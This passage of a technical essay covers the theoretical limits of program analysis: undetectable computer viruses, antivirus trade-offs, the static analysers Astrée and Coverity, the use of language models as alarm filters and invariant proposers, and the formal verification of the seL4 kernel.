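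For other choices of B, whether a program is a virus is decidable. Under one choice, every program is a virus, so the property is trivial. Under another, every program is a virus except a single program, which halts on some input. This property is not extensional, because other programs compute the same function as the exception and are viruses.

Scanners usually face the narrower question of whether a file is a program infected by a virus they already know. This is semi-decidable, because one can infect every possible program in turn and compare each result with the file. But Bonfante and colleagues construct a virus for which it is not decidable. They then ask whether a scanner could flag a larger set, containing all the infected programs and otherwise only programs that behave exactly like one of them, which would be acceptable false alarms. A decidable set of this kind is easy to find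 for a virus that simply attaches its own text to the front of a program, but none exists for the virus they construct.

### A virus that defeats every detector

Cohen's argument produces a different virus to evade each detector. He also remarked that for any particular virus, some detector can catch it. *An Undetectable Computer Virus* (2000), by David Chess and Steve White, seems to contradict this remark by describing one virus that no error-free algorithm detects.

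Spinellis summarises their virus as one that can evolve to contain the detection program itself. Suppose a virus has a replaceable subroutine that examines the virus's own text, and the virus spreads only if the subroutine does not classify it as a virus. Each time it spreads, it gives its copy a new, randomly chosen subroutine. For any detector `D`, one possible version of the virus has `D` as its subroutine. If `D` flags that version, it never spreads, so the warning is a false alarm; if `D` does not flag it, it spreads undetected.

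This "one virus" is an infinite family of programs, so there is no contradiction with Cohen. Each detector fails on a different member, but for any given member some detector gives the right answer. The proof requires that versions of the virus can be long enough to contain any detector and can run for as long as that detector needs. It also requires the detector to avoid both false alarms and missed viruses. A scanner that flags every program with this structure will catch every version of the virus, but it will also flag programs with the same structure that don't spread.

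### Viruses of bounded length

In 2003 Spinellis considered how to detect versions of a known virus when their length is bounded. If every version has at most L bits, there are fewer than 2^(L+1) of them. As long as each copying step finishes, we can generate the versions one after another until no new ones appear, and compare each with the suspicious file. The problem is therefore decidable, but this method can take an impractically long time.

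Spinellis showed that a fast and reliable virus detector would also solve the satisfiability problem, which is to determine whether a logical formula can be made true by setting each of its variables to true or false. With N variables there are 2^N combinations, and nobody knows a method that is fast for all formulas. The problem is NP-complete, meaning that a computer can check a proposed solution quickly and that every other such problem can be quickly converted into it.

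His virus consists of its copying function, a record of whether any combination has worked so far, and a counter c. Each new generation tests the formula on the combination given by the binary digits of c, updates the record and adds 1 to c. For the formula "(x₀ or x₁) and not x₀", the generations are as follows:

| Generation | Counter | Combination tested to produce the next generation | Formula | Record so far |
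|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | x₀ false, x₁ false | false | false |
| 1 | 1 | x₀ true, x₁ false | false | false |
| 2 | 2 | x₀ false, x₁ true | true | false |
| 3 | 3 | x₀ true, x₁ true | false | true |
| 4 | 4 | | | true |

The detector must now decide whether a program with the counter at 4 and the record at "true" is a descendant of generation 0. It is, because the formula is satisfiable. If the formula were unsatisfiable, the final record would be "false" and this program would not be a descendant. With 100 variables there are about 10^30 generations, too many to check one by one.

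Spinellis concludes that reliable detection of bounded-length viruses is NP-complete. His argument shows that it is at least as hard as satisfiability, but NP-completeness also requires that every correct "yes" have a proof that a computer can check quickly. A satisfying combination is such a proof for the viruses he constructs. He gives no such proof for bounded-length viruses in general, and the obvious candidate, a list of every generation between the original virus and the program being tested, may be far too long to check quickly.

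A less exact detector avoids the difficulty by flagging every program that contains the virus's copying function, whatever the record and the counter. It takes only as long as reading the file once. The only false alarms are programs that contain the function with a record the virus could never have produced. Spinellis thinks users would probably accept these.

### What antivirus products do

Practical scanners make similar compromises. The oldest method searches files for signatures, which are byte patterns from known viruses. According to Spinellis, searching a program of length N for a fixed pattern of length M takes at most N + M steps. This method misses any virus whose signature has not yet been recorded, and any version of a known virus that no longer contains the signature. Some viruses produce such versions by encrypting themselves with changing keys, and others by rewriting their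 own code while keeping its effect.

Short patterns also cause false alarms. Spinellis warned in 2003 that an 18-gigabyte disk full of music files probably contains any given four-byte pattern. There are about 4.3 billion such patterns, so if the bytes were random, each would occur about four times on the disk on average. A 16-byte pattern would practically never occur by chance, but a virus can break up a long pattern in more ways than a short one.

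Heuristic detection does not require an exact match. The scanner gives a program points for suspicious features, such as code that modifies other programs, and raises an alarm if the total exceeds a threshold. This can catch new viruses, but it can also flag a harmless installer. Lowering the threshold catches more viruses but raises more false alarms.

A scanner can also run a suspicious program for a limited time in an emulator, a simulated computer where it can do no damage. An encrypted virus has to decrypt itself before it can act, so the emulator may expose code that was not visible in the file. The time limit guarantees that the scan ends, but a clean result shows only that nothing suspicious happened in that environment before the limit. A program may wait longer, or may detect the emulator and behave differently. Thimbleby and colleagues mention viruses for the Intel 80486 processor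 that could detect whether they were running directly on the hardware.

Behaviour monitoring watches a program as it runs and stops it when it attempts something forbidden. A monitor can easily detect that a program is trying to write to a system file, even though it is undecidable whether an arbitrary program will ever do so. Cohen argued that exact detection by behaviour is also undecidable. His example was a compiler, which writes to program files for good reasons and spreads a virus only when it compiles certain inputs, so a detector would have to recognise those inputs by their appearance. This objection applies to a monitor that must separate all legitimate writes from all illegitimate ones, but not to one that blocks every write to certain files, including some that the user wanted. Monitoring can also come too late if the harmful part of a series of actions is over before the series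 looks suspicious.

Reputation systems use information from outside the program, such as how many computers already have it, how long it has been in circulation and which company signed it. They tend to flag new and rare programs, including harmless ones by small developers, and they can approve a well-known company's program after an attacker has tampered with it. A stricter method, the allow-list, permits only approved programs. The computer calculates a checksum, a short number derived from the file's contents, and looks it up in the list. Whether a file is on the list is an intensional property and easy to decide. The hard part is drawing up the list, and useful programs stay blocked until they are added.

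Independent laboratories test products on collections of malicious and clean files and report both misses and false alarms. Rice's theorem sets no limit on these scores, since every test collection is finite. Thimbleby and colleagues criticised ranking products by the percentage of viruses they recognise, because the percentage depends on how one counts variants. Counting superficially different texts as separate viruses can exaggerate both the threat and the products' success.

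A virus detector's false-alarm rate needs to be very low because most files are clean. Suppose one new file in 10,000 is malicious, and a detector catches 99% of malicious files and flags 0.1% of clean ones. Among a million new files, it will catch 99 of the 100 malicious ones and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so about one warning in eleven will be correct.

### An adversary who knows the verifier

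These products show that a tool can be useful even when it provably cannot work for all programs. Evans (2017), in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, concludes that impossible in general "doesn't mean hopeless" and that one should aim for solutions that work well in practice. For ordinary software, such solutions are often enough, because users will rarely notice if an analysis tool fails only on strange programs that nobody has a reason to write.

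Virus writers have a reason to write programs that detectors miss. Cohen's `cv` shows that anyone who has a detector can, in principle, construct a program on which it fails. In practice, an attacker can instead keep changing his program and testing it against the detector until a version passes. Suppose that a detector misses one in 1,000 of the variants he can produce, independently of one another. He needs 1,000 attempts on average, and has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 3,000. A detection rate of 99.9% on a laboratory's sample therefore gives little protection against someone who can freely test thousands of variants.

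Cohen recognized that if a monitor raises an alarm when a program infects files above a certain rate, an attacker who knows the rate can stay below it. He suggested changing the threshold so that attackers could not easily determine it, and noted that even an imperfect monitor may force a virus to spread slowly. Defenders can also keep part of the detector on their own servers, where attackers cannot study it, and limit or record attempts to test programs against it. Rice's theorem implies that no update will make a detector perfect, but it does not determine how much work an attacker needs to produce the next successful variant or how long that variant will remain useful.

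A detector can catch every virus without contradicting the theorem if it is allowed to raise false alarms. An allow-list containing only harmless programs would block every malicious program, however long an attacker searched for an exception, but it would also block infinitely many harmless ones. Cohen thought that restricting sharing whenever danger cannot be ruled out tends to make a system less and less usable, until it is isolated from everything else.

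Approving programs also does not limit which data they may process. An approved interpreter for a language such as Basic or Lisp can run any program in that language, and the computer treats that program as another file. Spinellis added that a badly written program may accidentally execute part of a document or picture that it was only supposed to display. To prevent both, one has to restrict what approved programs can do with their inputs. Cohen gave the example of a system that can only display files, which cannot spread an infection because it cannot modify anything.

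The limits on program analysis can also work against an attacker. Cohen discusses a malicious compiler that recognises when it is compiling an operating system's login program and secretly adds a backdoor for its author. It also recognises new versions of the compiler and adds its malicious code to them. It has to identify both programs from their text. Cohen's countermeasure was to rewrite both programs so differently that the malicious compiler could not detect, in the time available, that they did the same job as the old ones. It would then compile them without adding anything.

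## Static analysers in industry

Static analysis means examining a program's code without running it. Compilers do some of it when they reject a program that tries to add a number to a word. Separate tools called static analysers look for run-time errors, such as dividing by zero or writing past the end of an array, which would otherwise appear only when the program runs. Their makers have an easier task than the makers of virus scanners, because hardly anyone writes code to defeat a static analyser.

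Rice's theorem still applies. If we count a run-time error as a kind of output, "never causes a run-time error" depends only on a program's inputs and outputs, and some programs have this property while others don't. So no verifier can decide it correctly for every program. Like termination provers, which try to show that a program halts and may give up, static analysers don't always give the right answer. The designers of a static analyser have to choose whether it will miss some errors or report some that cannot happen.

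### Soundness and false alarms

An analyser normally attaches each warning to one operation, such as a division on line 40. A sound analyser warns about every operation that can fail. A complete one warns only about operations that can fail, so it raises no false alarms.

Some writers swap the meanings of "sound" and "complete" because they think of the analyser as reporting bugs rather than approving programs. Yannis Smaragdakis, a computer scientist at the University of Athens, points out in lecture slides that a sound verifier is a complete bug finder.

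For a non-trivial extensional property, a sound analyser that always halts must raise false alarms on infinitely many programs. If it were wrong on only finitely many, a finite table of corrections would make it perfect, which Rice's theorem rules out. Its errors are all false alarms because a sound analyser never certifies a program that lacks the property.

We can also list false alarms one by one. Let V be such an analyser, and let `c` be the program from the second proof of Rice's theorem, which has the property exactly when V does not certify it. Since V is sound, it cannot certify `c`, so `c` has the property and V's warning is a false alarm. If we correct V's answer for `c` and build a new program in the same way from the corrected analyser, we get another false alarm, which the original V also raises. We can repeat this step indefinitely and find a new false alarm each time.

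Each correction makes the analyser strictly better, so no sound analyser for such a property is the best possible. Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato (2018) prove a more general form of this result in *Program Analysis Is Harder Than Verification*.

### Abstract interpretation

Many sound analysers use abstract interpretation, a theory that Patrick and Radhia Cousot published in 1977. The analyser goes through the program step by step, but with descriptions of sets of values in place of single values. The simplest description is an interval. Take this program, where `x` is a whole number from 0 to 10:

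```python
def f(x):
    y = x
    return 100 / (x - y + 1)
```

The division is safe, because `x - y` is always 0. An analyser that records only an interval for each variable cannot establish this. It computes the smallest possible value of `x - y` by subtracting the largest `y` from the smallest `x`, and the largest possible value in the opposite way. An analyser that also records the relation between `x` and `y` gets a better result:

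| Expression | Intervals only | Intervals and the relation y = x |
|---|---|---|
| `x` | [0, 10] | [0, 10] |
| `y` | [0, 10] | [0, 10] |
| `x - y` | [−10, 10] | 0 |
| `x - y + 1` | [−9, 11] | 1 |
| `100 / (x - y + 1)` | warning: the divisor may be 0 | 100 |

The intervals allow combinations such as `x = 0` and `y = 1`, which never occur, but they contain every value that does occur, so the analysis is sound. Each step of an abstract interpretation may add impossible cases but must never omit a possible one. The same interval arithmetic also bounds the outputs of neural networks.

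An analyser also loses precision where two paths through a program meet. If one branch sets `x` to 1 and the other sets it to −1, the smallest interval that covers both is [−1, 1]. This interval contains 0, so a later division by `x` causes a false alarm. The analyser can avoid the false alarm by following the two paths separately, but 20 such branches in a row produce about a million paths.

Loops need a further device. Consider

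```python
i = 0
while i < 100:
    i = i + 1
```

An analyser that went through the loop one round at a time would find the intervals [0, 0], [0, 1], [0, 2] and so on for `i` at the top of the loop. It would finish this loop after 100 rounds, but for some loops the interval would grow forever. So the analyser uses widening, which replaces a rising upper limit with infinity. The interval [0, ∞) covers any value that further rounds could add, so the search stops. One more round then narrows the result. Only values up to 99 pass the test `i < 100`, and the loop adds 1 to them, so `i` lies in [0, 100] at the top of the loop.

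Because of widening, the analysis finishes even when the program runs forever. Flight-control software is designed to run this way, reading sensors and moving control surfaces in a loop until someone switches it off.

A sound analyser must also account for rounding in machine arithmetic. For real numbers, (x + 1) − (x − 1) is always 2, but École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer* gives a short C program that computes this expression for x = 1,125,899,973,951,488 and prints 134,217,728.

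### Astrée and the Airbus flight-control software

Researchers at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris began writing Astrée, an analyser for C programs, in November 2001. They wanted a sound tool that raised no false alarms on one family of programs, aircraft control software. *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software* (Blanchet, Mauborgne and colleagues, 2003) estimates that false alarms at a rate of 5% on a few hundred thousand lines of code would take several person-years to examine by hand.

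They developed the tool on a program of 132,000 lines that had been in use for ten years without a run-time error, so they could assume that practically every alarm was false. An earlier analyser raised 1,200 alarms on it. They traced alarms back to their causes and added descriptions for what intervals could not express. One addition was the octagon, which records limits on the sum and difference of two variables and so covers the relation y = x above. Another was an ellipsoid for digital filters, which are common in control software and smooth a signal by combining it with earlier values. After these changes, 11 alarms remained, and 3 on some versions of the program.

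Finding relations between variables takes a lot of computation, because the program has about 10,000 global variables, which form some 50 million pairs. Astrée therefore looks for relations only within small groups of variables that occur together in the code. It formed 2,600 groups with an average of four variables each, and only 400 of them improved the result. Restricting the analysis to useful groups cut the running time from 1 hour 40 minutes to 40 minutes.

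In November 2003, according to the École Normale Supérieure, Astrée proved that the Airbus A340's primary flight-control software, 132,000 lines of C, had no run-time errors. The analysis took 1 hour 20 minutes on an ordinary PC and raised no false alarms. Airbus then applied the tool to the A380 before its first flight in April 2005. Cousot (2007) puts that aircraft's flight-control software at a million lines. *Static Analysis of Run-Time Errors in Embedded Real-Time Parallel C Programs* (2012) reports that Astrée reached zero false alarms on Airbus programs of up to that size in a few hours.

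These results took a lot of human work. *Astrée: from Research to Industry*, by the Airbus engineers Delmas and Souyris, describes the analysis of a control program of about 200,000 lines. Each run took six hours, and the first raised 467 alarms. Many came from a single component that the program used repeatedly, where frequent widening had made the intervals far too large. The Astrée team added an option to widen less often, which reduced the number of alarms to 327.

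Many of these concerned a function that estimates values between the entries of a table. The function divides by `C2[G2] - C2[R3]`, the difference between two entries. In the case the engineers examined, `G2` is always `R3 + 1`, and neighbouring entries differ by more than 1, so the divisor cannot be zero. But the analyser had lost the relation between `G2` and `R3`, just as the interval analysis above loses the relation between `y` and `x`. The engineers inserted an instruction to analyse this part of the code separately for each value of `R3`. The next run raised 11 alarms.

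At least one of the 11 alarms was real. The program checks that two hardware inputs are both at least 25, then reads them again and divides by their sum. The inputs can change between the two readings, so the check does not rule out a division by zero. The engineers eventually reduced the number of alarms to zero.

They had to account for every alarm because one alarm can hide others. Souyris and Delmas, in *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software*, give an example in which `X` is a whole number from 0 to 10:

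```c
Y = 1/X;
Z = 1/X;
```

Astrée warns only about the first line. It assumes that a program stops at its first error, so `X` cannot be 0 when the second line runs. Programs often do stop after a division by zero, but a program that writes past the end of an array may continue with corrupted data, and then the rest of the analysis no longer applies.

A result of zero alarms also depends on assumptions that users supply. Delmas and Souyris specified the range of each sensor input, replaced the sine and cosine functions with models that return some value between −1 and 1, and limited the main loop to 3,600,000 cycles, or ten hours at one cycle every 10 milliseconds. If a sensor delivers a value outside its stated range, the proof does not cover what happens next. The absence of run-time errors also does not imply that the software steers the aircraft correctly. Showing this would require a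 specification of correct behaviour and a proof that the software meets it, like the proof for the seL4 operating-system kernel.

Rice's theorem does not rule out an exact analysis of these programs. They request no extra memory while they run and contain no recursion (functions that call themselves), so the amount of memory they need is fixed. Whether such a program can ever reach a run-time error is decidable, because one could in principle check all of its states. However, if a program has 10,000 variables of 32 bits each, the number of possible states has more than 96,000 digits. The obstacle to an exact answer for these programs is therefore the amount of computation it would take, although the École Normale Supérieure gives undecidability as the reason for accepting false alarms.

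Blanchet and colleagues also cite a theoretical result that for any finite class of programs some abstraction gives full precision. A table of correct answers would do the same, so this is not surprising. It was uncertain whether people could find an abstraction that worked on a whole family of programs, including ones not yet written. They did so for control software, but that success does not carry over to software in general. Astrée accepts many C programs, but *Static Analysis of Run-Time Errors in Embedded Real-Time Parallel C Programs* reports that the tool cannot analyse most of them precisely and efficiently. Delmas and Souyris warn that even for control software, any change to a program may bring back so many false alarms that the tool's makers have to adapt it again.

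### Coverity and the users' patience

Coverity, which began selling a static analyser in 2002, made its tool unsound on purpose. The tool tries to find as many errors as it can, but does not try to prove that none remain. *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later*, an account by its developers, explains that this let them start with the easy cases and skip whatever caused trouble, including whole files. By December 2009, about 700 customers had used the tool on more than a billion lines of code.

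An unsound tool can still raise false alarms, and the developers found that these largely determined whether anyone used it. If more than 30% of the reports were false, people began to ignore the tool, and real errors got lost among the false ones. For its established checks, the company aimed to keep false reports below 20%. It usually chose to reduce false alarms even when that meant finding fewer bugs. The first few reports mattered most, because customers who found that the first three were false tended to dismiss the whole product.

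These percentages are the share of reports that are false. The École Normale Supérieure instead measures false alarms as a share of the operations in a program, which can give a very different figure. In a program with 100,000 operations, a rate of 1% by this measure means 1,000 false alarms. If the program also contains five real errors, more than 99% of the reports are false.

Coverity's figures also depend on the judgement of users, who often marked a report as false because they did not understand it. One programmer insisted that the C standard allows writing one element past the end of an array, which it does not. The developers dropped some checks because the results were too hard to explain. For many years they did not report timing errors in parallel operations, although these were not especially hard to find. But they could make the analysis that suppresses false alarms as complicated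 as they liked, because users never saw it.

Companies did not always welcome better detection either. One company had fixed about 1,200 of 2,400 reported errors when a new version of the tool reported 3,600. The manager there was furious because his team's progress seemed to have vanished and because the old version had missed so many errors.

Even when a static analyser's reports are correct, the bugs it finds may not matter much. Haldar's *Bug finding and static analysis in the real world* summarises a study at Google in which very few of the bugs a static analyser found were serious or had caused problems in use. The researchers' explanation was that Google's code passes through many other checks, such as reviews by colleagues, automatic tests and trial releases to a few users. On this view, the main benefit of static analysis is finding some bugs earlier and more cheaply. A company with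 fewer checks might gain more from the same tool.

### "Soundy" analysers

Many analysers fall between Astrée and Coverity: their designers aim for soundness but make exceptions. *In Defense of Soundiness* (2015), a manifesto by program analysis researchers, calls these analysers "soundy". It argues that every practical whole-program analyser of this kind with reasonable precision and speed is unsound somewhere, and that most researchers outside a small circle of experts do not realise this.

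Smaragdakis, one of the manifesto's authors, defines a soundy analysis as one that handles most features of a programming language soundly and a few features unsoundly on purpose. Experts know which features these are. His list includes

- reflection, by which a program can look up one of its own functions by name while it is running and call it,
- dynamic loading, which brings in new code during a run,
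- `eval`, which treats a piece of text as program code and runs it, and
- `setjmp` and `longjmp`, a pair of C functions that let a program jump back to an earlier point.

Python's `exec`, a close relative of `eval`, shows why designers ignore such features:

```python
x = 1

def g(command):
    exec(command, globals())     # run the text in command as a program
    return 100 / x
```

If `command` is the text `x = 0`, the division fails. A sound analyser without access to the text must allow for any effect, including changes to every variable in the program. It then warns about almost every later operation that could fail, and most of these warnings are useless. A soundy analyser ignores the line with `exec`, computes `x` as 1 and gives no warning.

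A clean report from such an analyser therefore proves something only about runs in which the ignored features do nothing that the analyser fails to account for. This may be as good as a sound result for a program that never uses these features, but worth very little for a web application that loads most of its code as it runs. To judge a report's value, users need to know which features the analyser ignores. Published soundness proofs may not help them, since Smaragdakis notes that such proofs usually cover a limited version of the language without the difficult features.

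Astrée also supports only a limited part of C. If a program contains something unsupported, the tool rejects it with an error message, so the user can't mistake an unanalysed program for one that passed.

### Finding an invariant and checking one

The interval [0, 100] in the loop example above is a loop invariant, a statement that holds whenever the program reaches the top of the loop. An analyser has to find its own invariants. A different kind of tool asks the user for an invariant and only checks it, which is often much easier. Take this program:

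```python
def h(inputs):
    x, y = 0, 0
    for item in inputs:
        x = x + y
        y = y + 1
    return 100 / (x + 1)
```

If a user proposes the invariant "x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0", the tool has to check three things. The invariant holds at the start, when both variables are 0. If it holds before one round of the loop, it holds afterwards, because x + y and y + 1 are then at least 0. It also implies that x + 1 is not 0, so the division is safe. The loop may run any number of times, but each check concerns at most one round, and for simple arithmetic like this an algorithm can always carry it out.

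The shorter statement "x ≥ 0" is also true at the top of the loop every time, but it fails the second check. If all we know is that x ≥ 0, then x could be 0 and y could be −1, and x would become −1. So a user may have to propose a stronger statement than the one they want to prove, and the hard part is finding what to add. An interval analysis would find the right invariant for this program by itself, but in other programs the invariant may involve relations that no existing analyser looks for.

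Cousot and colleagues compare program analysis and verification in a general setting. They define an analyser as an algorithm that takes a program and returns a statement about it from a fixed collection. A verifier takes a program and a statement from that collection, and answers "true" or "don't know". Both always halt. By Rice's theorem, neither can be both sound and complete for non-trivial extensional statements. They ask whether one can turn any analyser into an equally powerful verifier, and vice versa.

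An analyser is easy to turn into a verifier, which runs the analyser and checks whether its result implies the statement to be verified. This check is always possible because, by definition, an algorithm can determine whether one statement in a collection implies another. If the collection is finite, a verifier can also be turned into an analyser, which tries every statement and returns the strongest one that the verifier confirms. This requires a reasonable verifier, which confirms at least one statement about each program and also confirms whatever follows from the statements it has confirmed, singly or together.

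The reverse can fail when there are infinitely many statements. Suppose the collection contains the statement "halts on the input 0 within n steps" for every number n, and one statement that is true of all programs. The verifier only has to run the program for n steps. An equally powerful analyser would have to return the statement with the smallest n for which it is true, or the statement true of all programs if the program never halts on 0. It would therefore decide, for every program, whether that program halts on the input 0, which is impossible.

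The paper claims this result for every infinite collection of statements, but its proof covers only this one, and the general claim is too strong. For the statements "the program's text has at most n characters", one can try n = 0, 1, 2 and so on until the verifier answers "true", as any reasonable verifier eventually must. The first n it confirms gives the strongest statement. In the halting example, the search may go on forever. So finding is harder than checking for some infinite collections, but not for all.

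### Language models as filters and as sources of invariants

Large language models can help recognise false alarms and find the missing invariants, the two jobs that made Astrée laborious. Their effect on soundness depends on how their answers are used.

If a model deletes the alarms it classifies as false, the combined tool is no longer sound unless something else checks each deletion. Suppose an analyser raises 1,000 alarms, of which five are real, and the model keeps each real one with a probability of 98%, independently of the others. The probability that it keeps all five is 0.98^5, or about 90%. Coverity's customers, who want a short list of likely bugs, might welcome such a filter, but it would be unsuitable for Airbus, which uses Astrée to prove that no run-time error can occur. A model that only sorts the alarms, putting the most likely errors first, preserves soundness as long as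 somebody checks the whole list.

A model can propose invariants without compromising soundness, however unreliable it is, as long as a sound tool checks them. A wrong proposal fails the check and wastes only time, so the model can often be wrong if it eventually proposes a right invariant and each check is fast. This guarantee covers only what the tool checks. If the model also translates the program into another language or writes the specification, it can introduce mistakes that the proof will not reveal.

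The instructions that Delmas and Souyris added to their program illustrate the difference. One type tells Astrée to analyse a piece of code separately for each value of a variable. A language model could safely insert any number of these, because an unhelpful one only makes the analysis slower. Another type states an assumption that Astrée accepts without proof, for example that the sine function never returns more than 1. If a model added a false assumption, Astrée might certify a program that divides by zero.

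## A proof about one program, the seL4 kernel

Astrée's proofs about flight-control software cover run-time errors but not whether the software steers the aircraft correctly. The seL4 project proved this stronger kind of result about an operating-system kernel, the part of an operating system that has unrestricted access to the hardware. The kernel controls which program runs next and which memory each program may use, so a fault in it can affect everything else on the computer. The paper *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) reports a proof of functional correctness, meaning that the kernel's C code always behaves as a written specification allows. It also reports a proof that every call to the kernel finishes.

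seL4 is a microkernel, which leaves file systems and almost all device drivers to ordinary programs. In 2009 it consisted of 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, which is written directly in the processor's instructions.

### Three descriptions of one kernel

The proof connects three descriptions of the kernel. The abstract specification defines what each operation does but not how. The executable specification adds data structures and algorithms. The team wrote it as a prototype in the programming language Haskell, and a tool translated it into the language of their theorem prover. The third description is the C code, which the team wrote by hand to make the kernel fast.

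The scheduler, which picks the next thread (a separately running sequence of instructions), shows how the first two differ. Simplified and rewritten in Python, they look like this:

```python
def allowed(threads):                  # abstract specification
    return {t for t in threads if t.runnable} | {idle}

def schedule(queues):                  # executable specification
    for queue in queues:               # highest priority first
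        for t in queue:
            if t.runnable:
                return t
    return idle
```

The abstract specification lets the scheduler choose any runnable thread or the idle thread, which does nothing. The executable specification searches the queues in order of priority. To connect the two, the proof has to show that `schedule` always returns a member of `allowed(threads)`. This holds only if every thread in the queues still exists, since otherwise `schedule` might return a deleted thread. The proof therefore also has to show that all kernel operations, including those unrelated to scheduling, preserve the invariant that every thread in a queue exists.

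A lower description refines a higher one if the higher one allows everything the lower one can do. To prove this, Klein and colleagues defined which states of the two descriptions correspond, for example which queues represent which set of threads. They then showed that whenever the two are in corresponding states and the lower one takes a step, the higher one can take a step that makes their states correspond again. As with loop invariants, each argument concerns a single step, but together the arguments cover runs of any length.

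The C code refines the executable specification, which refines the abstract one, so the C code also refines the abstract specification. Any statement of the form "if this is true before a call, that is true afterwards" that is proved about the abstract specification therefore also holds for the C code. The proof allows user programs to change any memory they have access to in any way, so it covers malicious programs too.

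### Checking a proof and finding one

The team used Isabelle/HOL, an interactive theorem prover. A person writes the main steps of a proof, and the software fills in details and checks the result. Stripped to its essentials, checking is a short program, and so is the most naive way of finding a proof:

```python
def check(statement, proof):
    known = []
    for step in proof:
        if not follows_by_a_rule(step, known):
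            return False
        known.append(step)
    return statement in known

def find(statement):
    for proof in all_possible_proofs():      # shortest first
        if check(statement, proof):
            return proof
```

`check` always stops, because a proof has finitely many steps and a computer can test each one against a fixed list of rules. Whether a given text is a proof of a given statement is therefore decidable. `find` stops if the statement has a proof and otherwise runs forever. In a logic as expressive as Isabelle's, whether a statement has a proof is only semi-decidable.

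This applies to proofs with every step written out. The scripts that people write for a theorem prover also contain commands that start a search, which may never end. Isabelle can export the finished proof in full, and a small, simple program can check it independently. Anyone who doubts the result needs to trust that checker and the rules of the logic, but not the people who wrote the 200,000 lines of script or the software that helped them.

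Isabelle lets users write "sorry" in place of a missing proof and continue. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, the team removed the last "sorry" from the functional correctness proof on 29 July 2009.

### What the proof cost

Klein and colleagues give these figures for the three descriptions:

| Description | Source code (lines) | Isabelle text (lines) | Invariants | Proof that it refines the description above (lines) |
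|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract specification | – | 4,900 | about 75 | – |
| Executable specification | 5,700 (Haskell) | 13,000 | about 80 | 110,000 |
| C code | 8,700 | 15,000 | 0 | 55,000 |

Including libraries and generated proofs, the proof was 200,000 lines long, or about 23 lines for every line of C. Designing and programming the kernel took 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20 person-years. Of these, 9 went into tools and libraries that other projects could use, and 11 into seL4 itself. The team expected a similar kernel to need about 6 person-years of proof.

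Finding invariants and proving that the kernel preserves them took about 80% of the effort on the first refinement. The second refinement took less than 3 person-years, compared with 8 for the first, because it needed no invariants on the C code.

Before the team began verifying the C code in earnest, student projects and a port to another processor had uncovered 16 defects in it. Verification found another 144. Most were typos, misreadings of the specification or updates missed in some parts of the code, but many could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole.

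Later changes can also take a lot of work to verify. One new feature affected less than 5% of the code but took about a person-year to verify, because it broke invariants that other parts of the kernel relied on. By contrast, a system call that combined a few existing ones took a day to write and less than a week to verify.

### The proofs in 2026

According to *seL4* (Heiser, 2026), the proofs have since grown to well over a million lines. They now include two security properties, integrity (a program cannot change data without authorisation) and confidentiality (a program cannot learn information without authorisation). Separate tools prove that the compiler's output, the binary code that the processor executes, behaves as the C proof assumes, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

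The following table combines the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* and more recent news with Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project*, which covers binary code. Each "yes" applies only to particular kernel settings for that processor type.

| Processor type | Functional correctness | Integrity and confidentiality | Binary code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | yes | yes | yes |
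| 64-bit Arm | yes | yes | no |
| 64-bit RISC-V | yes | yes | yes |
| 64-bit x86 | yes | no | no |

The proofs for two important variants of seL4 are still incomplete. One variant supports systems in which safety-critical and less critical tasks share a processor. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026), it has a functional correctness proof on RISC-V, while the proof for 64-bit Arm is still in progress. The proof work uncovered some of the faults fixed in that release. The other variant uses several processor cores at once, but Heiser reported in March 2026 that the proofs covered only one core.

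The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* claims that nobody has found a functional correctness defect in verified code since 2009. Over the same period, people found defects in every kind of unverified code in the kernel. Release 17.0.0 fixed more such defects after an audit of code outside the proofs, and the Foundation thanks the AI company Anthropic for reporting a number of them.

### What the proof assumes

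The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what can still go wrong. The main assumptions are:

- The hardware works as the formal model predicts. A cosmic ray that flips a bit in memory can invalidate any conclusion of the proof.
- About 340 lines of assembly code on Arm, and a similar amount on other processors, are correct. They handle entry to and exit from the kernel and manage the processor's caches.
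- About 1,200 lines of boot code bring the kernel into a correct initial state. The step-by-step argument above needs such a state to start from.
- Devices that can write to memory without going through the processor do not overwrite the kernel.
- For confidentiality, secrets leak only through channels that appear in the model. The Foundation knows this to be false, because a program can learn something from how long operations take.

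Errors in the theorem prover are also possible, but the Foundation considers them much less likely to cause trouble than the assumptions above.

The proof also doesn't establish that the specification describes what users want. Klein and colleagues concede that a cynic could say the code has "precisely the same bugs" as the specification. They reply that the specification is a third as long as the C code when both are written in the same notation, uses simpler concepts and excludes whole classes of errors. Later security proofs show that the specification has some of the properties users care about. But users' expectations are informal, as Heiser points out, so no proof can show that a specification meets all of them.

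### Choosing a program that one can verify

If we treat the kernel's state and a request as the input and the new state as the output, functional correctness is an extensional property. It has the form "always gives an acceptable answer", so no algorithm can confirm it for every program that has it. This does not prevent a proof about seL4, because the program on which a verifier fails depends on the verifier. (With fixed memory, the question is even decidable in principle, as for the Airbus software.)

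The seL4 team also had a freedom that a general-purpose verifier lacks. The verifier must accept whatever program it receives, whereas the team could change the program when a proof proved too difficult. The search for twin primes from the first section shows how much this can help. Whether `next_twin` halts on every input depends on an old problem in number theory. With a limit on the search, the difficulty disappears:

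```python
def next_twin_below(n, limit):
    for m in range(n + 1, limit):
        if is_prime(m) and is_prime(m + 2):
            return m
    return None
```

This program always halts because its loop has a fixed number of iterations. It computes a slightly different function, and its callers must handle `None`, but for most purposes it works just as well.

Klein and colleagues made many choices of this kind. They banned some features of C, including `goto`, calls through function pointers and taking the address of a local variable. They kept interrupts off for most of the time the kernel runs, so that other code could not intervene halfway through an operation, and had the kernel check for waiting interrupts at a few chosen points. They left decisions about memory allocation to user programs, so they had to prove only that the mechanism works, not that anyone uses it sensibly. During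 the second refinement they made 54 changes to the C code solely to make the proof easier. The resulting kernel was still about as fast as comparable ones.

### Trained networks

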